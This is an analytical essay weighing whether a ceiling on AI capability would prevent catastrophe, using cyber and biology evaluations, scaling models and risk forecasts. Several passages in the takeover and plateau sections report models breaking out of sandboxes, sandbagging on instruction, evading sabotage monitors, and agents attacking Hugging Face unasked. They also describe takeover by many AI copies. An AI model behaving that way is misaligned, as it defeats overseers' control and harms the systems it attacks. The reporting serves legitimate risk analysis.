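# A capability ceiling as protection against AI catastrophe: the argument and the evidence

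## What a capability ceiling is and why some people hope for one

A capability ceiling is a level of performance that AI systems can never pass. Some researchers fear that a future AI system could kill millions of people or end humanity's control over its own future, either in pursuit of its own goals or in the service of people who want to cause such harm. Only a sufficiently capable system could do this, so a ceiling below that level of capability would prevent the catastrophe, whatever the system's goals and whoever used it.

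The logic of this argument is hard to fault, and people who worry a great deal about AI accept it. Their doubts are about whether such a limit exists, how high it is and whether it would hold.

### Where the hope fits in the argument about AI risk

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the case for existential risk from AI to two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities a system would need to threaten humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in the human population that lasts thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI holds political power and people otherwise live much as they like. The time frame is a few thousand years.

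Humanity survives if either premise is false, and Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Both make the first premise false. In the other two stories, extremely powerful systems arrive but the second premise is false. In the alignment story, the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. The four stories are like the layers in the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention. Each has holes, but humanity survives as long as one layer stops the danger. The paper also assigns rough probabilities to the layers, which bear on how likely a low enough ceiling is.

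People who hope for a capability ceiling are hoping for what Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau, a technical limit that rules out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. A plateau "requires very little of us", they write, whereas a ban needs rival companies and governments to agree and keep agreeing, and alignment and oversight need technical solutions that still work as the systems grow stronger. If AI did plateau, safety researchers could turn to less dramatic harms, such as systems that misfire or spread misinformation. A plateau would also deal with misuse, which alignment alone does not, since a perfectly obedient system is still dangerous when a terrorist group gives the orders. The definition deliberately covers destruction through both misaligned AI and misuse.

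The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, gives a simpler list of three ways humanity could survive. A severe technical obstacle could flatten the capability curves before AI is able to overpower humanity. The problem of aligning AI with human values could turn out much easier than expected, or solve itself. Or people could stop the race towards superintelligent AI with a moratorium that lasts until there are guarantees of safety. The list has no separate entry for oversight of hostile systems. Häggström warns that the three overlap. An obstacle might only delay superintelligence until, say, 2070, and alignment researchers might solve their problem in the extra decades. Or developers might give up because they face both an obstacle and heavy regulation, when they could have overcome either one alone.

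He takes the first possibility seriously because he thinks growth curves of this sort eventually level off into something like an S, but he sees no strong reason to expect that soon. His main argument is that anyone who opposes action to halt the race is implicitly assuming that an obstacle, or easy alignment, is so likely that a halt is not worth the trouble. He asks such people to put a number on that likelihood and defend it.

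The inference needs some qualification, because a person might oppose a halt because they rely on oversight or think that a particular kind of halt would do harm. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the second argument in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He expects very dangerous AI eventually and wants it to come later, but he thinks a pause on very large training runs would probably backfire if the dangerous systems will come from methods unlike today's, because researchers would work on better algorithms instead. His objection is to limits on the size of training runs, so it would not apply to a moratorium on the whole race, if anyone could enforce one. The bet that Häggström describes still seems a fair account of most opponents' position, and few of them state the odds.

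### Measuring how far AI has to go

Discussions of ceilings use the term compute for the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). Better software gets more out of the same calculation, so researchers also use the term effective compute for compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs half as much calculation for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Because these quantities grow so fast, people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

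The danger threshold is the lowest level of a capability at which AI could cause a given catastrophe, so it depends on the catastrophe. In Häggström's version of the hope, AI must stop short of being able to overpower humanity. The technical plateau described by Cappelen and colleagues must also stop AI before it could enable a terrorist group to destroy humanity, so its threshold can be no higher than Häggström's and may be much lower. The threshold may be lower still for catastrophes that kill millions. How much a ceiling below each of these thresholds would reduce the risk, and what hazards would remain, is a large and separate question.

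Another difficulty is that AI has many capabilities, and they do not rise together. Byrnes gives the example of chess programs. Each new version of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, easily beats the one before it, with no sign of levelling off, but no chess engine is going to take over the world. A ceiling protects people only if it applies to the abilities that a catastrophe requires.

### Three kinds of ceiling

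A fundamental ceiling holds for every method and every budget because it follows from physics, mathematics or the nature of the task. The standard physical example is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, uses this limit to estimate the maximum efficiency of AI chips. One joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If each floating-point operation on 8-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits, a chip can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ such operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10¹³, roughly six and a half orders of magnitude below that limit.

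This limit resembles other fundamental limits in two ways. First, it bounds only the energy efficiency of ordinary chips. A bound on what AI can do also depends on how much energy is available and how much intelligence the software gets out of each operation. Second, it holds only under certain conditions, in this case for operations that erase information. Reversible computing, a so far largely theoretical design that avoids erasing bits, could go beyond it.

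A method-bound ceiling limits one way of building AI, but another method might pass it. In his post, Byrnes says he believes that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have such a ceiling. He thinks they will always be bad at certain things that matter a great deal, and that AI will transform the world only when researchers find different algorithms. Some people who share this belief have theoretical reasons, while others expect data or compute to run out first. Byrnes is annoyed when people conclude from this that AI is safe. He cites an essay by the writer Venkatesh Rao, which ends by claiming that a language model will not become a powerful agent but an AI trained with a robot body could. Byrnes replies that if this is right, people will obviously build AI with robot bodies sooner or later, and we will have to ask whether that AI is dangerous. He thinks he would worry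 slightly less if plain language models were enough, because he expects their replacements to be harder to make safe.

In June 2026 he added a note to the post saying he regretted using the word "plateau", because language models might go on improving at some things indefinitely and still never acquire the missing abilities. From here on, "plateau" means a period in which measured capability stops rising, whatever the cause and however long it lasts. The "technical plateau" of the survival stories, which lasts for thousands of years, is a ceiling in these terms. A plateau can occur without a ceiling, for instance if developers run short of money for a few years. A method can also have a ceiling on one ability while its scores on everything else keep climbing.

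A resource ceiling depends on how much money, electricity, data or chip production there is at a given time. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent, after which AI could expand only as fast as electricity supply does. But the same note estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures by a factor of around 3,000, so the ceiling would rise as more power stations were built. A ceiling set by money is harder to classify. Cappelen and colleagues observe that if funders lose interest and progress stalls, the result could be called either a technical or a cultural plateau, since science itself depends on investment, talent and norms.

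Their paper also discusses two common arguments for a technical plateau: that planning abilities cannot come from making language models larger, and that there is too little human-made data to train new generations of them. The first describes a method-bound ceiling and the second a resource ceiling. They reply that both may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. This limited claim seems right, since neither argument gives a reason why every later method should fail. A third argument, that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning because intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, would imply a fundamental ceiling. Such a ceiling would offer less protection than it seems to, since an AI may not need to be superintelligent to threaten humanity.

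### Why a slowdown is something else

Much of the public case for this hope rests on arguments about exponential growth. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published by the American think tank Brookings, starts from the fact that exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever. It adds that by 2024 the industry itself seemed to recognise that scaling up training "has hit a wall", with more data and computing time producing diminishing returns. The usual illustration is bacteria, which in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* multiply until they reach the edge of the petri dish. *Strengthening the argument for intrinsic AI safety* uses the same example to argue that the Earth's limited resources put a ceiling on the "IQ" that AI can attain.

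The premise is true, but it supports only the existence of some ceiling somewhere. Finite systems come in all sizes, so that ceiling could be above the danger threshold. Diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling within reach either. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is a good test case because its argument against existential risk appeals to scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used in training. These are smooth power laws over more than six orders of magnitude and show no explosive growth. In a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error. If that fraction is a fifth, the first tenfold increase brings the error from 100 to 80, the next to 64 and the one after to about 51. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the error by less, but the error keeps falling.

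A small model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the difference between a slowdown and a ceiling exact. Its measure of capability, Y, is the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR: the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. The first equation is

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute, A is the multiplier that algorithms contribute, and A × C is therefore effective compute. The second describes how algorithms improve:

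dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ greater than zero

where E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. From this and some facts about past growth the paper derives that the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. It still doubles.

If E stops growing altogether, the second equation makes A^β rise by the same amount every year, so A keeps increasing without limit, though ever more slowly. In this model, a freeze on hardware therefore delays capability but does not cap it. Capability has a ceiling only if algorithms have a limit that the second equation leaves out, or if F levels off, so that more effective compute no longer lengthens the tasks that AI can do. The model neither predicts nor rules out F levelling off, because it assumes only that F is differentiable, which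 means roughly that its curve has no jumps or corners.

A slowdown may well be coming, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives an economic reason. Investors could in theory pay for several more orders of magnitude of compute, but with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and uncertain returns, they will tend to invest in steps, releasing products and looking at the income before deciding whether to invest more. Larger projects also take longer from start to release. These delays would help anyone who wants more time for safety work, but the argument doesn't identify a level at which AI would stop improving.

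### What has to be true for the hope to work

The hope for protection from a ceiling needs four things to be true together:

1. A ceiling exists, in the abilities that the catastrophe would require.
2. It lies below the danger threshold.
3. It binds every method that anyone will try.
4. It lasts for as long as the protection has to last.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. Landauer's limit satisfies the first condition for energy efficiency and leaves the second open. A permanent weakness in language models might satisfy the first two and fail the third. A shortage of electricity might limit every method for a decade and then end, which would leave the world in Häggström's mixed case, where the outcome depends on what people did with the delay. Discussions of distant timelines most often blur the last condition. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about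 AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) found many people who dismiss the danger because they think superintelligence is hundreds of years away. Even if they are right, superintelligence would only be delayed, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that adequate safety methods might take even longer to develop.

The following sections test these conditions against the evidence, starting with the second, because judging whether a limit is low enough requires knowing how low it has to be.

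## How low the ceiling would have to be, and what risk it would leave

If AI can already do what a catastrophe requires, a later ceiling won't prevent one, though it might keep the danger from growing. It therefore makes sense to start with what current systems can do.

Nobody can measure a danger threshold directly without a catastrophe. The nearest substitutes are tests by government institutes and the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, above which their own rules require stronger safeguards. Companies choose these thresholds by judgement and sometimes move them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). A company may also set its threshold well below the true danger level to leave a margin. A model that crosses a company's threshold has probably come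 closer to the danger threshold but may not have reached it.

### Large cyberattacks

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It had never given a model that rating before. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a whole attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, in February. On 7 August, it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

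Some of the evidence behind the rating is stronger than the rest. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, acknowledges that memory may have inflated this score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 serious flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

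Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) carry more weight, because the institute doesn't sell the models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

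These results have important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was defending the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today (*UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine). They also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

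Breaking into a network is also only part of what a catastrophe requires. To kill large numbers of people, an attack would have to do physical damage or cut off essential services for longer than a society can cope without them, and there is little evidence on whether AI could do either. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, no model had yet completed Cooling Tower, its simulated industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had cautioned after Mythos Preview's earlier failure on Cooling Tower that the result did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems.

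AI incidents in 2026 have done damage, though nothing close to a catastrophe. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

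A ceiling at the level of today's models would therefore leave most of the cyber risk in place. If OpenAI's assessment is right, the skills in its Critical definition already exist. The remaining obstacles to a catastrophe are safeguards, human defenders and the difficulty of doing lasting physical harm, and a ceiling would strengthen none of them.

### Biological weapons

The assessments for biology are less alarming. Anthropic has a threshold called CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In September 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it found that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either.

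One exercise behind the November verdict gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants who worked on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that people working without it would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed it, which makes it hard to say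 how far below the threshold the model is.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show a similar pattern. The model does well at troubleshooting laboratory work, scoring 48.4 per cent on 156 questions that scientists wrote from procedures they had used themselves, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4 per cent. OpenAI tests for its Critical level in biology with harmless stand-in tasks in which a model predicts the results of experiments. Higher scores in the table are better.

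| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, best result | Indicative Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble properly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

On a further task, about mutations in an evolving bacteriophage, a lower score is better. Astra's best score was 12.58, and the threshold is 9.40. The new model hardly improved on the old one at two of the three tasks in the table, though it improved much more in cybersecurity. OpenAI chose these thresholds through internal discussion and advice from outside experts, calls them preliminary and expects to change them, so they are only a rough guide to how much better a model would have to become before it was dangerous.

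The most direct evidence about misuse by amateurs comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, in which novices attempted laboratory work. Of those with help from AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The trial gives no sign that AI made novices more dangerous, but it used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested the models of 2026. A trial in which so few people in either group succeed also has to be very large to detect a modest effect.

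The trial is consistent with the troubleshooting scores, because a model can answer questions about failed experiments better than most experts and still be of little use to a beginner who lacks hands-on skill. It might help a trained scientist much more, and such people are already a concern. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

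If the companies' judgements are right, a ceiling at today's level would keep AI from giving much help with new kinds of biological weapon. This is a substantial benefit, and biology is still the area where a ceiling could help most. Anyone who could get past the safeguards could still get help with known weapons.

### Takeover by AI systems

Official assessments of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) give little information about a ceiling because they measure behaviour as well as ability. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Most of the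 tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

That is a welcome change in the model's tendencies, but it doesn't show that the newer model would be less able to escape if it tried, and the hope for a ceiling depends on models being unable to escape. Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than previous Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

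Some of the relevant abilities are already visible. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught when instructed to, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its own models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed as a limitation that it could be wrong.

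None of this amounts to an ability to overpower humanity. But Cappelen and colleagues think a takeover may not need superintelligence, a system far cleverer than any human, though people often assume it would. They borrow the idea of supernumerosity from Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (2024). In this scenario, millions of AI systems, each about as capable as a person, control large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. If their goals conflicted with people's, strategic competition between the two sides could destroy humanity.

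A ceiling on how capable each AI system is would not limit the number of copies, which matters because AI systems are easy to copy. Training a human expert takes decades and has to start again with each new person, but a company that has trained one model can run as many copies as its chips allow. A million copies working without pause would put in 8.76 billion hours a year, as much as about 4.4 million people working 2,000 hours each. The cost can be roughly estimated from the Zero Energy test, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, a million copies working all year would cost about $96 billion. The price would differ for other kinds of work, and there might not be enough chips to run that many copies.

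The argument has two weak points. Human-level systems could not simply seize the economy and the weapons, so people would first have to give them much of that control. The copies would also have to act together, and there is some evidence that agents can. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to attack it. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked, which is far from a bid for power.

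Svarc makes a more general objection in *Defending Alignment*, a reply to Cappelen and colleagues. Nation states seek power and have goals that conflict with other people's, yet this alone is not a strong reason to think they will destroy humanity. That argument would need a concrete mechanism leading from conflict to destruction. Svarc accepts that power is useful for almost any goal, but says it doesn't follow that an AI would do best by seeking power to the point of destroying people, since it might also want to avoid violence or defer to humans.

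Cappelen and colleagues reply to critics that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which works only between powers of roughly comparable strength. They argue that humans therefore could not plausibly deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. They also say that states, too, pose a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years.

The point about deterrence applies strongly to superintelligence but much less to a population of human-level systems. If a ceiling held AI at about human level, people could still threaten, bargain with and outmanoeuvre it, and use other AI systems to help. A ceiling there would reduce the risk of takeover considerably without removing it. To remove it, the ceiling would have to be well below human level in the abilities that matter, such as long-term planning, deception and persuasion. AI may already be past that level in some of them. METR's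 time horizons have reached at least 16 hours, and Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI systems could out-persuade champion debaters.

### Gradual loss of control

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau would not reduce what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. This risk grows as many connected systems slowly become more fragile, until an event they would once have survived brings them down. Kasirzadeh distinguishes it from decisive risk, the risk of one abrupt catastrophe that someone with central control could trigger, such as a nuclear war.

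Vredenburgh models accumulative risk on a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash in reserve. For a long time this caused no dramatic failures, because a bank that ran short could borrow from the others. There was therefore no pressure for stricter rules, and eventually the system could no longer absorb a shock. Vredenburgh thinks widespread use of AI without adequate safeguards could weaken political, economic and military institutions in the same way, even if no single system were very capable.

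Cappelen and colleagues reply that their framework already covers this case. If relatively weak AIs drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, they were powerful enough to cause extinction, so by definition there had been no technical plateau. This keeps their argument consistent but makes a technical plateau much harder to achieve, because the ceiling now has to be below the level of the weakest AI that could ruin a civilisation over centuries of heavy use. Nobody knows where that level is, and existing systems may already be above it.

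The tests that companies and AISI run cannot settle the question, because each one examines what a single model or a group of agents can do in a limited task. Accumulative risk depends mainly on how widely institutions rely on AI and how well they would cope if it failed. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the resilience of social systems and developing something like the stress tests that central banks use on commercial banks. People would need such tests with or without a ceiling. She also thinks the account of existential risk should include futures in which people survive with very poor lives, perhaps because AI has taken most of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition left this out, though they doubt it is likely.

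### What continues after the frontier stops

Even if the best AI systems stopped improving tomorrow, more people would gain access to similar abilities every year. The most capable models are currently closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service. The developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts and train the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber requests in a test designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it once people have copies.

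AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag across capabilities in general at about four months.

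While the frontier keeps moving, open models lag behind it, and defenders with access to the best closed models can use that lag to prepare. If the frontier stops, open models catch up and the lag disappears for good. With a lag of four to seven months, abilities like those of GPT-6.2 Astra would be available without safeguards within the year.

Open models may take longer to catch up. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether they would reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026. The one test of a newer model suggests that the jumps are hard to match. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi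 K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Still, a ceiling would give the followers all the time they needed, and a delay of two or three years matters little when the protection has to last for centuries.

Costs would probably go on falling too. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and would have paid $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at its developer's advertised price. The gap was wider between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. Developers would also get better at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI expects that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve on its Zero Energy results, and none of these requires a more capable model.

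A small calculation shows why wider access matters even when ability stays the same. Suppose that each group with dangerous intentions and access to a capable model has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With n such groups, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each group has a one in a thousand chance (p) of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent with ten groups and about 63 per cent with a thousand. These numbers are invented, and real groups are not independent of each other, but the risk generally rises with the number of groups (n). A ceiling on ability may stop p from rising, but cheap and open models increase n.

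Defenders can lower p, however, and a ceiling might help them do so. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, says each round has left fewer and subtler flaws. But Mythos 5.2 then found roughly twice as many as its predecessor had been finding. If models stopped getting stronger, AI would gradually run out of flaws to find in a given piece of software, provided its owners kept fixing them. Programmers would keep writing new code with new flaws, and many organisations run old systems they cannot easily repair, but well-maintained software could become much safer than it is now.

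A company can send a repair to every copy of its browser within days, but protecting people against a new disease means developing, testing and producing a vaccine and then persuading them to take it. If AI stayed at a constant level of ability, cyber risk could therefore rise for a few years and then decline, while the risk from biological weapons would be more likely to keep rising as more people gained access to it.

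### What a temporary plateau would do

The discussion so far has assumed that the frontier stops advancing for good. A plateau might instead last five or ten years, and its effects would depend heavily on what caused it and how people responded.

Its main benefit would be time, especially for safety researchers, who could study one generation of systems thoroughly before the next arrived. Two recent pauses show what companies can do with even a few weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and network controls, and it held back a larger training run until 28 August. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, as HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic*. It is moving dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring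 and safeguards. But both companies chose to pause because they were worried about safety. A plateau that disappointed investors could instead reduce safety work, since a company short of money may cut its safety staff along with other employees.

A plateau might also ease competition. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single participant can stop. If companies expected the next model to be only slightly better than the last, reaching it first would be worth less, and governments might find it easier to agree on rules. But companies in a plateau can't tell whether it is a ceiling. Some would conclude that there was nothing left to race for, while others would expect large rewards for finding a way past the obstacle and might become more secretive.

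It is uncertain how long the plateau would last, partly because current models can help to end it. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. If the 1.9 figure held for the research needed to overcome the obstacle, a problem that would otherwise take ten years would take a little over five.

Unused compute is the danger people discuss most, and its size depends on why progress stopped. Suppose the existing method has reached its ceiling but companies keep buying chips. If their total compute doubled every year, they would have 32 times as much after five years. A researcher who found a better method could apply all of it at once, and AI might make several years' worth of progress in a few months, leaving little time to test each step. If progress stopped for lack of chips or electricity, there would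 be no such stockpile, but researchers would still improve their algorithms, and those improvements would take full effect when supplies recovered. A collapse in funding would slow both the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms, so it would probably produce the smallest jump.

Safety work done during a plateau may also fail to carry over to the AI that follows. Much of the current monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI already finds Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it wants to develop ways to check alignment without relying on it. A new kind of AI might produce no readable reasoning at all, which would confirm Byrnes's worry about the successors to language models. Research on securing computer networks, containing agents or defending against pandemics would stay useful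 however AI is built, so it is a better use of a plateau whose end nobody can predict.

Complacency is another risk. During a long plateau, people would give AI more responsibility, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that the more deeply a society builds AI into its economy, the harder it becomes to remove. Many people would also come to treat the plateau as a ceiling. Even expert evaluators can misjudge how long an obstacle will hold. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt.

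## How likely a low enough ceiling is

Someone who thinks a protective ceiling is more likely than not may still be running a large risk. How confident they need to be depends on how dangerous AI would be without a ceiling and on how much risk they are willing to accept.

### How sure one would have to be

Let d be the probability of a catastrophe if no ceiling prevents it, and let c be the probability that a ceiling does prevent it. The remaining risk is (1 − c) × d. To keep it at or below an acceptable level r, c has to be at least

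1 − r/d

If d is already at or below r, nobody needs a ceiling. Otherwise, the greater the danger from AI without a ceiling, the surer a person has to be that a low enough one exists.

Cappelen and colleagues describe four survival stories, each a layer of protection. They estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity by multiplying the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. Leaving out the first layer, the technical plateau, gives d. One of their imaginary forecasters, the "cultural plateau fan", gives a ban a 30 per cent chance of saving humanity, alignment 20 per cent and oversight 10 per cent, so for this person d is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. To accept a risk of 5 per cent, this forecaster would have to be about 90 per cent sure of a ceiling (1 − 0.05/0.504), but gives it a 5 per cent chance.

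The table repeats the calculation for all five forecasters. The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the others follow from the formula.

| Forecaster | Chance of a technical plateau | Chance that AI destroys humanity | Risk without a plateau (d) | Confidence needed for a 5% risk | Confidence needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% | none | none |
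| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 60% | 92% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 21.6% | 24% | 79% | 96% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 47.9% | 50.4% | 90% | 98% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% | 93% | 99% |

Only the strong optimist is confident enough of a plateau, but doesn't need one, because the other three layers already reduce the risk to one in a thousand. The moderate optimist is nearly confident enough if we accept a 5 per cent risk, but that is a lot to accept for the end of humanity.

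These figures are illustrations, and they vary enormously. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable because they find difficulties with every layer, and they argue that the overall risk is at least 5 per cent. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working. The paper puts this person's overall risk at roughly 24 to 81 per cent, though the lower figure should be about 32, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

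Two groups of critics would move d in opposite directions. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the layers depend on one another in a way that raises the risk. Much of the oversight of powerful AI would probably rely on other AI systems, which nobody could trust if alignment had failed. Someone with no idea how likely each layer is to work might give each a 50 per cent chance, for a total risk of 6.25 per cent. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives the two equal weight. Once alignment has failed, the first kind is useless, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The total risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375 per cent. Grossi calls this "roughly a 33% increase", but the increase is 50 per cent (the extra 3.125 points are a third of the new total). Also separating out oversight that amounts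 to banning the research brings the total to 10.4 per cent.

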